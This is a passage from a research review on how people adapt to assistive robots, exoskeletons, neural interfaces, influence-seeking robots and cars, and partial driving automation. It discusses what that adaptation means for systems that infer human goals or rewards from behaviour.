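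The proposed fix is to let old evidence fade, using $\ell_t = k\,\ell_{t-1} + v_t$ with $k$ below 1. If $k$ is 0.9, the mug's lead can never pass 10, and seven pushes to the right cancel it no matter how long the person pushed ahead before. Evidence from early exploratory movements would also fade, but so would good evidence. The paper leaves testing with users to future work.

The analysis also explains the hovering. In a simplified setting with no obstacles, where the person's commands don't drive the arm directly, the program moves the arm to the average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. The commands shift this resting point, and the arm follows. Aronson and Short compare it to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. In the candy game, the cups lay inside the triangle formed by the three false goals, so a suitable balance of probabilities would hold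 the arm above a cup.

The person had a definite target that was missing from the program's list, and kept the program uncertain in order to reach it. An observer who took the program's probabilities at face value would wrongly conclude that the person could not decide among three places. The failure is worse if the target lies outside the triangle. Under pure assistance, no command can keep the arm there, so the record will contain no success from which to infer what the person wanted.

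*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day study in the home of a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia, who controlled a mobile robot through sleeves that picked up faint electrical activity in his forearm muscles. Over the last seven days, when the control set-up was fixed, the time he took to fetch a cup and drink from it without automatic alignment fell by about 33 seconds a day. The researchers often retrained the program that recognised his gestures, but its test accuracy showed no significant trend over that week, which suggests that much of the improvement came from him getting better at using the robot.

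He also changed more than his steering. The robot could line itself up with an object he named, but its camera had a narrow view and the robot sometimes mistook a cup for its lid. Over several sessions, he began to place objects where the camera could see them and to name them more specifically. A system that learns rewards or goals from behavior would not normally model these choices as responses to the robot, so it might infer from where he put his cups that he preferred the table arranged that way. This is one person's experience, so it cannot show how common such adaptation is.

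### Two hours to learn to walk

People can take longer to adapt physically to a robot than to adjust how they steer one. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) trained 15 newcomers to walk on a treadmill with motorised frames on both ankles. After a test day, each person had five training days, each starting with 72 minutes of practice. The researchers measured energy use through breathing and compared walking with assistance to walking while wearing the device with no torque applied.

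Before training, a standard pattern of assistance reduced energy use by 10% on average. After training, the same pattern saved 31% in the group with the best results. Someone who judged the device on the first day would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the energy this pattern could save a trained user. Adjusting the pattern to each person raised the saving to 39%. Poggensee and Collins attribute about half of the total benefit to training and a quarter to customisation.

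Across all 15 people, energy use took 109 minutes of assisted walking to come within 5% of its predicted final level. The type of practice mattered:

- Five people who always had the standard pattern took 218 minutes and ended with a 28% saving.
- Five people whose pattern varied widely at first, and then less as an algorithm closed in on their best setting, took 131 minutes and saved 31% with the standard pattern.
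- Five people whose algorithm started again each day, so that the pattern kept varying widely, levelled off after 81 minutes but saved only 17.5%.

Each group had only five people, so the comparisons are rough, and all the participants were young and healthy. But the last group's energy use settled soonest, and at a worse level, which is a warning for anyone who waits for behaviour to settle before fitting a human model. In *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms*, a later analysis of the ten people in the other two groups, Poggensee and Collins (2024) suggest that shorter studies may have recorded a way of walking that was only locally best, meaning that small changes would not improve it but a larger change would.

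Short experiments can also make people seem to have finished learning when they haven't. If the data stop early, a fitted learning curve tends to level off too close to the last measurements, and so underestimates how long learning takes. Previous estimates for exoskeletons ranged from 18 to 90 minutes. Even within this experiment, the learning time depended on what was measured. The mechanical power people took from the standard pattern was still falling after their energy use had levelled off, and took 175 minutes to settle.

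The algorithm that customised the assistance is close to a reward learner that already knows what to optimise. It tried each pattern for two minutes, ranked the patterns by energy use, and searched for the person's best one. The best timing of the torque emerged quickly, but the best strength kept rising for all five days. A fitted curve put its convergence at about 1,900 minutes of optimisation, far beyond the 360 minutes people had, so that number is little more than a guess. Participants initially found the standard pattern too strong and later became comfortable with it. Reading the first reaction as a fixed preference for gentle assistance would have held back the setting that later helped them most. (The experiment didn't measure preferences directly, so it cannot show whether people's tastes changed along with their skill.)

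Some devices may take less than two hours to learn. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit*, people carrying a 20.4 kg load wore a soft suit that assisted the hips. Their energy saving rose from 6.2% in the first session to 10.5% in the third and then stayed about the same, so two 20-minute sessions may have been enough to learn to use the suit. The saving was still 10.1% five months after training. For devices like these, a developer could fit a model to trained users and expect it to stay accurate for a while if the device stays the same.

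### When the interface is learning too

Brain and muscle interfaces use a decoder, a program that translates electrical signals from the body into commands for a cursor or robot. The decoder often changes while the person is learning to use it. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) distinguishes training with a fixed decoder, where only the person learns, from methods that retrain the person and decoder in turn, and proposes optimising both at once. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a six-hour experiment with ten people in which a co-adaptive system improved decoding accuracy by about 20%. Because accuracy depends on both the person and the decoder, this improvement alone does not show how much of it came from the person.

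*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), from the group behind the cursor game, takes up this question. Fourteen people tensed their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target, while 64 electrodes recorded the muscle activity. During each five-minute trial, the decoder that turned this activity into cursor movement refitted itself about every 20 seconds. Although the decoder began with random settings, people could learn to follow the target within a trial.

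The researchers varied how far the decoder moved towards its newest estimate at each update. Tracking improved less with the fast decoder than with the slow one. Orange's *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* reports that people's muscle strategies also changed less. A decoder that closely follows the latest data may therefore leave people with nothing stable to learn. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the team sees a chance to design interfaces that shape what users do, for example to encourage muscle activity in rehabilitation.

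To measure how people adapted, Madduri and colleagues fitted a linear rule that predicts muscle activity from the state of the task, such as the distance to the target. They refitted it for each period between decoder updates and treated changes in the rule as changes in the person. Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the fitted rule also depends on which situations the decoder puts the person in.

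For example, suppose someone's effort equals the cursor's error up to an error of 1, and then stays at 1 because the muscle can do no more. When the decoder is poor and errors are around 2, a straight line through zero fitted to effort against error has a slope of 0.5. When the decoder improves and errors shrink to 0.5, the slope is 1, so the person seems to have become twice as responsive even though they are following the same rule.

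Waggoner proves that the opposite is also possible. A person's rule can change in such a way that the changes cancel out within each fitting period, producing the same estimates as for a person whose rule never changes. Both problems undermine claims about the user alone, but not the finding that decoder speed changes how the pair behaves. The proof establishes only a possibility, so it does not show that the 14 participants' apparent adaptation was an illusion.

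Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder that do not depend on what the person is doing, so that researchers can separate the person's response from the situations the decoder creates. Longer experiments with fewer resets would also help distinguish temporary adjustments from lasting ones. Turning off a robot's assistance for some trials works on a similar principle, although using such trials to test values raises further problems. Practice alone does not make ordinary usage data from a co-adaptive interface safe to fit a model to. The developer has to keep the decoder fixed long enough to observe the person, or vary it in a known way.

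## Robots that predict how far a person will adapt

The shared-control programs described so far were designed on the assumption that people would steer as if nothing were helping them. Other researchers assume that people will change what they do, and try to predict how far. In most of this work, the programmer gives the robot the reward for the task, so the robot has to estimate how ready the person is to change but not what the person values. A reward learner would have to estimate both. This research has also produced some of the best evidence on what people do when a robot disagrees with them.

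### A person with a short memory

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room, and one of them has to walk backwards. The robot's sensor points forwards, so the pair does better if the robot faces the door. The person doesn't know this and would rather face the door themselves. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe such a person with their bounded-memory adaptation model.

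In the model, the person always follows one of a few modes. A mode is a plan for the pair, such as turning the table clockwise until the robot faces the door. The person remembers only the last $k$ steps and assumes that the robot is following the mode it followed most often in those steps. The person then switches to the robot's mode with probability $\alpha$, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches after the first disagreement.

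The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it keeps a probability for each of five possible values and updates them by Bayes' rule. Say it starts with 20% on each. The two have pulled in opposite directions once, so each knows what the other wants, and the person now pulls their own way again. Someone with adaptability $\alpha$ does this with probability $1-\alpha$. Multiplying each 20% by that number and rescaling gives the third row of this table:

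| Adaptability $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the person insists | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| After the person switches instead | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The average estimate of $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the person switches, and falls to 0.25 if they insist. If they insist a second time, it falls to 0.17.

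The update is less decisive when the robot can't see the person's mode directly. With a joystick, a push to the left might be a slip. Suppose people who want the left-hand object push left 80% of the time, and people who want the right-hand one do so 20% of the time. Someone who initially wanted the left-hand object and has just seen the robot head right will push left with probability $0.8 - 0.6\alpha$. One such push lowers the average estimate of $\alpha$ only to 0.35. The robot therefore has to track joint probabilities for the person's goal and their adaptability.

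The program can misjudge people if its memory is too short. In a pilot study of 30 people with a memory length of $k=1$, the person and the robot sometimes switched plans at the same moment. When the person then went back to their original plan, that was also the plan the robot had just abandoned, so the program counted a stubborn person as adaptable. This happened in 23% of the samples, and some participants were very unhappy with the robot. With $k=3$, the program could tell that the person was returning to their own plan.

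### When to guide and when to yield

A table doesn't move if two carriers pull against each other, so a robot rewarded only for finishing the task will eventually yield to a stubborn partner. When a person guides a robot arm with a joystick, though, only the arm's motion affects the task, so a program that maximised the task reward would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for every step in which the arm appears to be heading for a different goal from the person's.

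In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 and the other goal 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32. The extra point for the better goal offsets about three steps of disagreement. A person takes $1/\alpha$ steps to switch on average, so guiding them is worthwhile, very roughly, if $\alpha$ is above a third. The full calculation also includes discounting, the robot's uncertainty and the distance still to go. The remaining distance can decide the outcome. In simulations, even a completely stubborn user sometimes ended up at the robot's goal, because the arm had nearly reached it by the time the program had inferred that the user wouldn't give way.

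The experiment had 51 participants, who used a joystick to have an arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person first chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then made the *other* bottle the better goal. This was meant to stand for cases where, say, one bottle is too heavy to leave until last. Everyone did the task three times under one of three policies:

- The one-way robot inferred which bottle the person wanted and helped them get it.
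- The mutual-adaptation robot estimated the person's adaptability and guided or yielded accordingly.
- The fixed robot always went to the better goal.

With mutual adaptation, 12 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's goal in at least one trial, and 9 did so in the last trial. With the one-way robot, only 2 of 17 changed goal at any point, so the robot's behaviour caused most of the switching.

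Performance was best with the fixed robot, and significantly better with mutual adaptation than with the one-way robot. Performance here meant the reward, which was 11 if the arm went to the bottle the person hadn't chosen and 10 if it went to the one they had. Higher performance therefore means that the arm went to the unchosen bottle more often, and doesn't show that anyone was better off.

People rated their trust in the mutual-adaptation robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average. This was significantly higher than their trust in the fixed robot, but not significantly different from their trust in the one-way robot. I would not put much weight on the comparison with the fixed robot.

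The experimenters had warned the other two groups, but not the fixed robot's users, that the robot "has a mind of its own".

A robot that can predict which people will adapt to it can use that prediction to steer them towards its own goal. Its calculation doesn't check whether that goal is good for the person. The designer sets the rewards, including the penalty for disagreement, which determines how much say the person has. If the penalty is zero, the robot never yields. Letting the robot resist is reasonable in some cases, because people do choose unstable grasps or stack heavy things on fragile ones, and a robot that always obeys will help them do it. But trust ratings are a poor safeguard against bad goals, because the robot yields to the people who would otherwise be most annoyed with it.

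In an online table-carrying experiment with 43 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that participants were more likely to adapt to the robot if they began with more trust in it and less confidence in themselves.

### Giving way, learning a fact or changing one's mind

Someone who switches bottles may still want the first one but think arguing with the robot isn't worth the effort. They may have concluded that the robot knows something about the bottles. Or they may have come to prefer the second bottle for its own sake. Only the last is value change. The other two are adaptation, but they lead to different behaviour later. A person who gave way should go back to the first bottle once the robot stops resisting, while one who trusted the robot's knowledge should stay with the second until they find out the robot was wrong. The bottle experiment ended without a trial that could distinguish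 these cases.

The experimenters interviewed the people who switched, and all but one gave reasons connected with the robot's behaviour. This helps show that the robot caused the switch, but not which of the three changes took place. The online studies recorded more detailed explanations. In one, people had to pass a robot in a hallway, and the robot at first took the same side as they did. Some switched because they thought it would be easier, some because of what the robot did, and some just to get to the other end. These reasons sound like giving way. In the table task, a few people guessed that the robot couldn't move backwards or wanted to face the door, which is closer to learning a fact, or at least to believing one. People's explanations of their own choices aren't always accurate, but there is little sign here that anyone had come to prefer a different way of carrying the table.

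In a study of 58 people who did the table task and then the hallway task, 79% of those who had insisted on their own way with the table did so again in the hallway. One of them had seen the robot yield and expected it to yield again: "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Of those who had adapted in the table task, only half adapted in the hallway.

So the model treats as fixed a trait that people had partly learned from the robot. A person can have a low $\alpha$ because they care a lot about the outcome, or because they have correctly learned that the robot gives in. The effect was weak, with adaptability in the first task explaining about 12% of the variation in the second. Still, a reward learner that treated insistence as a sign of strong preference would overestimate how much these people cared about which side of a hallway they walked on.

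### Learning one row at a time

In the bounded-memory model, people either copy the robot's plan or ignore it. In practice, they often learn one thing about a robot but not the rest. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) represents this with a table of payoffs, in which each row is a robot action and each column a human one. The robot knows the true payoffs, but the person starts with a mistaken table. Each time the robot plays a row, the person learns the true payoffs in that row with probability $\alpha$, which here is a chance of learning, not a willingness to give way. The person learns nothing about rows the robot hasn't played.

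Sixty people tried this with a real arm. The goal was to get as many objects as possible into bins over three rounds. The robot could knock a bin off the table when it reached for the nearest bottle, and it could lift the far bottle only if someone had emptied the water out first. Participants knew neither fact. The payoffs were the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves the bin | Also empties the bottle |
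|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers set the chance of learning at 90% and assumed people would start by clearing only cups. Trying for both bottles every time gives the robot an expected 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, or 7.56 in total. The best plan therefore starts with a deliberate failure, which shows the person what the robot can't do.

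A robot that assumes people learn the *whole* payoff table from any row instead picks up the nearest bottle first, because that gives 1 immediately. It then goes for both, and expects a total of 8.56. But a person who sees a bin fall off a table learns nothing about the weight of the far bottle. If people learn only the row they saw, the second round yields nothing and the expected total is 4.6.

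The real difference was smaller than these figures suggest but still substantial. Teams whose robot assumed row-by-row learning scored 42% more, or 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and entered the answer into the program. When the robot assumed whole-table learning, 6 of 10 people failed to empty the bottle in the second round.

Three of the eleven people in the row-by-row group emptied the bottle in the first round, before they could have known it was necessary, because there was enough time, a reason the model didn't allow for. The program treats the right response as proof that a person has learned the row, so it would have wrongly concluded that these three had learned it. If behaviour doesn't reliably show whether someone knows that a motor is weak, it probably doesn't reliably show what they value either.

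The notation causes another problem because a payoff table combines the value of an outcome with the person's belief about how to get it. The participants wanted full bins throughout, but their belief about which actions would fill them changed. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), which summarizes this work, instead describes people as changing their reward function to match the robot's. Combining value and belief does no harm if the aim is to predict the person's next move, but it would mislead a system that learns rewards.

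### Planning around other drivers

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that plans for its effect on other drivers. For each manoeuvre the car might make, the program works out the other driver's best response under an assumed reward function, then picks the manoeuvre with the best result for the car. The car will merge ahead of someone because the program predicts they will brake, whereas a car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles tends to wait for a gap. This planning also produced ways to influence drivers that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first.

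This is a Stackelberg game with the car as leader. In this model the driver always reacts by the same rule, so the hundredth merge should work as well as the first. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person met such a car 36 times across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout, and each time the car tried to slow them down. It worked at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car more often, and the simulator drivers got significantly further along the road. Online behaviour at the roundabout didn't change significantly, perhaps because people there had rarely yielded. The simulator drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the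 change. They had learned what the car would do, but a reward learner with a fixed observation model would infer that they had come to care less about safety.

Other researchers let the driver's rule change. As Sagheb and colleagues describe it, Xie and colleagues (2020) and Parekh and colleagues (2022) represent a person's strategy as a hidden variable $z$, and learn from repeated encounters how the robot's behaviour changes $z$ from one encounter to the next. The robot can then act in ways that lead the person to a more convenient strategy later. Tian and colleagues, whose newcomer misjudges the inertia of a robot arm, model the learning process itself, so that a robot can plan around what the person will learn from its movements. These methods relax the stationarity assumption, but those that learn $z$ still assume that the pattern of change stays the same. The variable $z$ can also stand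 for a strategy, a willingness to adapt or a preference, and a robot can use it to predict people well without anyone knowing which of these it represents.

### Keeping people guessing

If people stop yielding to a robot because they have learned to predict it, one remedy is to make the robot harder to predict. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reported early evidence that this works, and the 2025 paper developed the idea into a general method. The robot models both the person's current strategy and how that strategy slowly changes. In one simplified version, the robot gets extra reward for actions that leave the person uncertain about its aims.

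Eleven people tested that version by walking back and forth across a drone's path. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing up than a drone that always gave way at the same distance. In a driving study with 20 people, a car using the fuller method kept drivers at lower speeds than the older kind of car did. Drivers found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their behaviour more.

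Sagheb and colleagues call a robot influential if it changes what the person does and increases its own reward, a definition that leaves out the person's reward. In the driving studies the two rewards were largely opposed, since participants earned points for getting along the road and the car earned points for holding them back. The researchers present the work as a way to regulate influence, and they warn about its misuse. But a method that works by keeping people uncertain about the robot is hard to describe as help. It also makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because what they do depends on guesses about a machine designed to be hard to predict.

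*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much trust a car loses when its behavior makes people yield. Its controller tracks a driver's strategy, which can change within seconds, and the driver's belief about whether the car will yield, which changes over many encounters. Thirty people drove a simulator through 20 merges with each of three versions of the car. When the car was predictable and accommodating, people exploited it more over time, but their median trust was 5 out of 7. When it was unpredictable, they yielded, and median trust was 2. A version that switched between the two behaviors made people yield about as much as the unpredictable car did, with a median trust of 3. People felt significantly less comfortable with it than with the predictable car.

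The evidence for the controller's estimates of drivers' beliefs is weaker than the evidence for its effect on their driving. Beliefs can't be observed directly, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that actions alone don't determine them. They therefore computed the "true" beliefs afterwards by fitting the recorded driving under the same structural assumptions that the controller uses. The low error they report shows only that the estimates are consistent with the controller's model of drivers, which could still be wrong. The model also represents a driver's strategy as weights on making progress and avoiding collisions, which is the usual form of a reward function. A driver who expects the car to yield gets a higher weight on progress, so, as with the payoff table, a change in belief appears in the mathematics as a change in what the driver cares about.

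In some of the newest work, robots influence people to find out what they want. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with people who change goals partway through a shared task in which no action can be repeated. The robot does the jobs that would help with many goals, which leaves the person with jobs that help with only a few. If a robot in a kitchen chops the onions that both the soup and the curry need, the cook's next step will probably show which dish it is. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) extends the approach to opponents, who may have good reason to hide their goals.

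This could help a reward learner because it produces more informative behaviour, but the learner must account for the robot having narrowed the choices. A cook who reaches for the curry powder after the robot has done everything else may have been following a plan or may have formed one only then.

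## How drivers change when the car assists them

A car with partial automation stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Researchers have filmed people using such cars on ordinary journeys for weeks at a time, much longer than most experiments with joysticks or robot arms last. These drivers could crash, so they had a strong reason to behave as they normally would. But the researchers didn't assign them a goal, so we can't know for certain what the drivers valued.

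### Behavioural adaptation and its causes

Road-safety researchers were studying behavioural adaptation long before cars could steer themselves. Their usual definition comes from an OECD report, *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990). As quoted in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026), the term covers behaviour that may follow a change to roads, vehicles or road users and that was "not intended by the initiators of the change".

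Unlike the earlier definition of adaptation, the OECD's excludes changes that the designers wanted, such as keeping further back to avoid setting off a collision warning, and it does not address whether the driver's values changed. A reward learner has to account for both, because it can misinterpret a welcome change as easily as an unwelcome one.

Several competing explanations make different predictions. In the 1980s the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people drive so as to keep the risk they perceive near a level they are willing to accept. He called this risk homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. If a device makes driving feel safer, drivers should go faster, follow more closely or pay less attention until the perceived risk returns to that level. If the device would prevent 20% of crashes when nobody changed how they drove, the strict form of Wilde's theory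 predicts that riskier driving will cancel the whole benefit. A weaker version, risk compensation, predicts that it will cancel some of it. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a classic example from 1997, in which drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes left shorter gaps. On Wilde's account, drivers can take more chances without caring any less about safety, because the level of risk they accept hasn't changed.

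Another explanation is that assistance reduces the effort of driving. When the car controls both steering and speed, the driver has attention to spare and, on an empty motorway, little to do with it. If so, we would expect drivers to turn to phones, food and passengers soon after they switch the assistance on, and to do so more when the car steers than when it only controls speed. They would have no particular reason to drive faster.

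If growing trust is the cause, the change should be slower. Someone who has seen the car take a hundred bends correctly will probably watch the next one less closely, so monitoring should decline over days or weeks and increase again after the car makes a mistake. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, describes simulator experiments in Japan that fit the predicted response to mistakes. Drivers' trust fell after a failure and tended to recover after a period without errors.

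Drivers also learn what sets off a warning, how long they have before it gets louder, and what makes it stop. Their behaviour should then closely fit these rules, with lapses just short enough to avoid a penalty. A new sensor or a different time limit should change what they do even if the risk, the effort and their trust in the system stay the same.

Some apparent adaptation may be misunderstanding by drivers new to the technology. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) proposes telling the two apart by watching what happens with practice. Mistakes that come from misunderstanding should become rarer as drivers discover what the car cannot do. Harmful adaptation should persist or get worse, because drivers learn that sloppy driving works when the car quietly corrects it.

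### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. MIT's AgeLab ran the study with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The cars had Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for traffic ahead. After about 90 minutes of training, people used the car as their own and switched the assistance on when they liked. Analysts then reviewed video of the motorway driving and marked every second in which the driver was doing something else with eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming.

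During the study, Volvo dealers twice installed software updates that the researchers had not asked for. One kept the lane centring active more of the time, and the other made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. Reagan and colleagues therefore split the drivers into group A (ten people, before both updates), group B (ten, between them) and group C (nine, after both). The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent distracted:

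| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, though only the drop in eating, grooming and similar activities was statistically significant. By the second half of the month, they were more distracted with it. Growing trust would produce this pattern, but spare attention alone would not, because the car did as much of the work on the first day as on the last. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the start, and this hardly changed.

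Too much else differed between the groups to attribute group C's behaviour to the software. The training for groups A and B stressed the system's limits, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first. This may have led group C to trust the car from the first day. The researchers had also changed their recruitment to find people who drove more on motorways.

The rising trend in the other two groups is based on very little driving. In weeks three and four, the ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and those in group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7% therefore amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Almost all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, which rose from 1.1% to 24% of the time, while use of phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. Drivers in group A took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the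 time, up from 0.5%, while those in group B almost never let go. General complacency might explain why both groups changed, but not why they changed in different ways.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) had already reported growing disengagement, but its ten Volvo drivers are the people in group A, so it adds no independent evidence. IIHS later found errors in the video coding, had the footage recoded, and dropped ten Range Rover drivers from the analysis. In its correction, IIHS says the Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, however, 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the last two weeks. The odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold from the same drivers' first two weeks of using it (95% confidence interval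 3 to 33).

### Learning what the sensor measures

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of Tesla's Autopilot, shows more closely how people learn a system's rules. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation borrowed 2020 Model 3s for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot didn't use it to monitor attention. If the sensor registered no force for a while, the car displayed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written message with instructions to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the icon usually turned red within about 15 seconds and a tone sounded, followed by two tones. If the driver still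 didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The sensor could not tell whether a driver was watching the road, and it could not detect a hand that lay still. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand in 52% of the cases that went no further than the initial reminder, and in eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed their hands. Newcomers who held the wheel as instructed still got warnings and had to find out what would stop them. Nudging the wheel ended 66% of the warnings, and turning a thumb dial on the wheel ended 14%. In 126 cases, the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

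| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Initial reminders rose by 26% and escalated warnings fell by 64%. This combination suggests drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car and what they had to do when the time ran out, since a change in attentiveness alone should have moved both in the same direction. In the seconds around an initial reminder, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things in week four than in week one. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

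Initial reminders also became about 0.4 seconds shorter, more likely because drivers had learned which movement the sensor would register than because they reacted faster. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel still took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in week four, the same as in week one. IIHS's president, David Harkey, comments in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

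Mueller and colleagues take the fall in escalations as a sign that firm safeguards can improve drivers' behaviour. Their figures support this, but the improvement was in behaviour the car penalised. The study examined only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side of them, so it does not show whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

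### Drivers who became safer, or did not change

Other field data look more reassuring. Varotto, Mons and colleagues (*Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, 2022) followed ten people in the Netherlands who drove leased BMWs and Teslas manually for a month, then with assistance available for two months. During those two months, the drivers were less likely to speed or to follow within one second of the car ahead.

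Much of this improvement comes from the car itself. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed and gap the driver selects, with four gap settings in the BMW and seven in the Tesla. Cars of one brand followed at short gaps less often than cars of the other, and Varotto and colleagues suggest that differences in the settings may explain this. Drivers were more likely to speed when they overruled the system with the accelerator. They were also more likely to speed the longer it had been since they switched the systems on. So the safer driving in the data doesn't necessarily mean that drivers became more careful.

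The Federal Highway Administration's own experiment, with 48 people in a simulator, is better evidence about the drivers themselves. Each person made four drives with lane-keeping assistance, a form of adaptive cruise control, both or neither. Those with assistance looked at the road ahead more, and getting used to it did not impair their response to an emergency in the last session. But the lane-keeping system did much less than Pilot Assist. It vibrated the seat when the car neared the edge of the lane and steered gently back only if the car crossed the line. Drivers still had to steer, so they had less attention for anything else.

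Findings on adaptive cruise control alone are mixed. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios list two studies in which drivers using it paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards, one that found no significant change in speed or following distance, and one in which drivers did no more secondary tasks but still reacted late in critical situations. These results can all be right, because a driver can keep to the same speed, stay off the phone and still be slow to notice that the car isn't braking. In the Volvo study, changes with cruise control alone were smaller than with Pilot Assist and went in different directions.

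The Department for Transport's review found that drivers generally did more secondary tasks with partial automation than without it, and that trust usually grew with experience. In one long-running field study, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do a secondary task with the system on as when driving manually, while newcomers tended to do less with it on. This difference matches groups A and B in the Volvo study.

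The review's findings on mental effort don't fit well with the idea that assistance frees up drivers' attention. Most of the studies found little or no difference in workload between assisted and manual driving, and a few found that assistance increased it. Watching a machine that might make a mistake also takes effort, especially for someone new to it. The review suggests that novelty may keep new users engaged and that real roads may demand more care than simulators. If so, drivers first come to trust the system and stop supervising it closely, and only then have attention to spare for distractions.

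Videos and sensors cannot record why people do these things. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed sixty Australian drivers by telephone and heard about nearly every mechanism. One participant's husband drove at 120 km/h where the limit was 100 because he expected the collision alarm and automatic braking to step in, which is close to Wilde's idea. Another driver used adaptive cruise control when tired because they thought it would react faster. Some people switched off warnings they found annoying, and one kept further from the car in front to avoid hearing them. These are recollections, sometimes about somebody else, and a few participants had hardly used the features in their cars. The interviews show that people have such reasons but not how common each one is.

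### Crash records and newer monitors

Crash records are weak evidence of how much of the safety gain drivers use up. IIHS reports little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which is consistent with Wilde's view. But most owners switch it on only occasionally, and mainly on motorways, where fatal crashes are already rarest, so it might barely change the crash totals even if no driver compensated for it.

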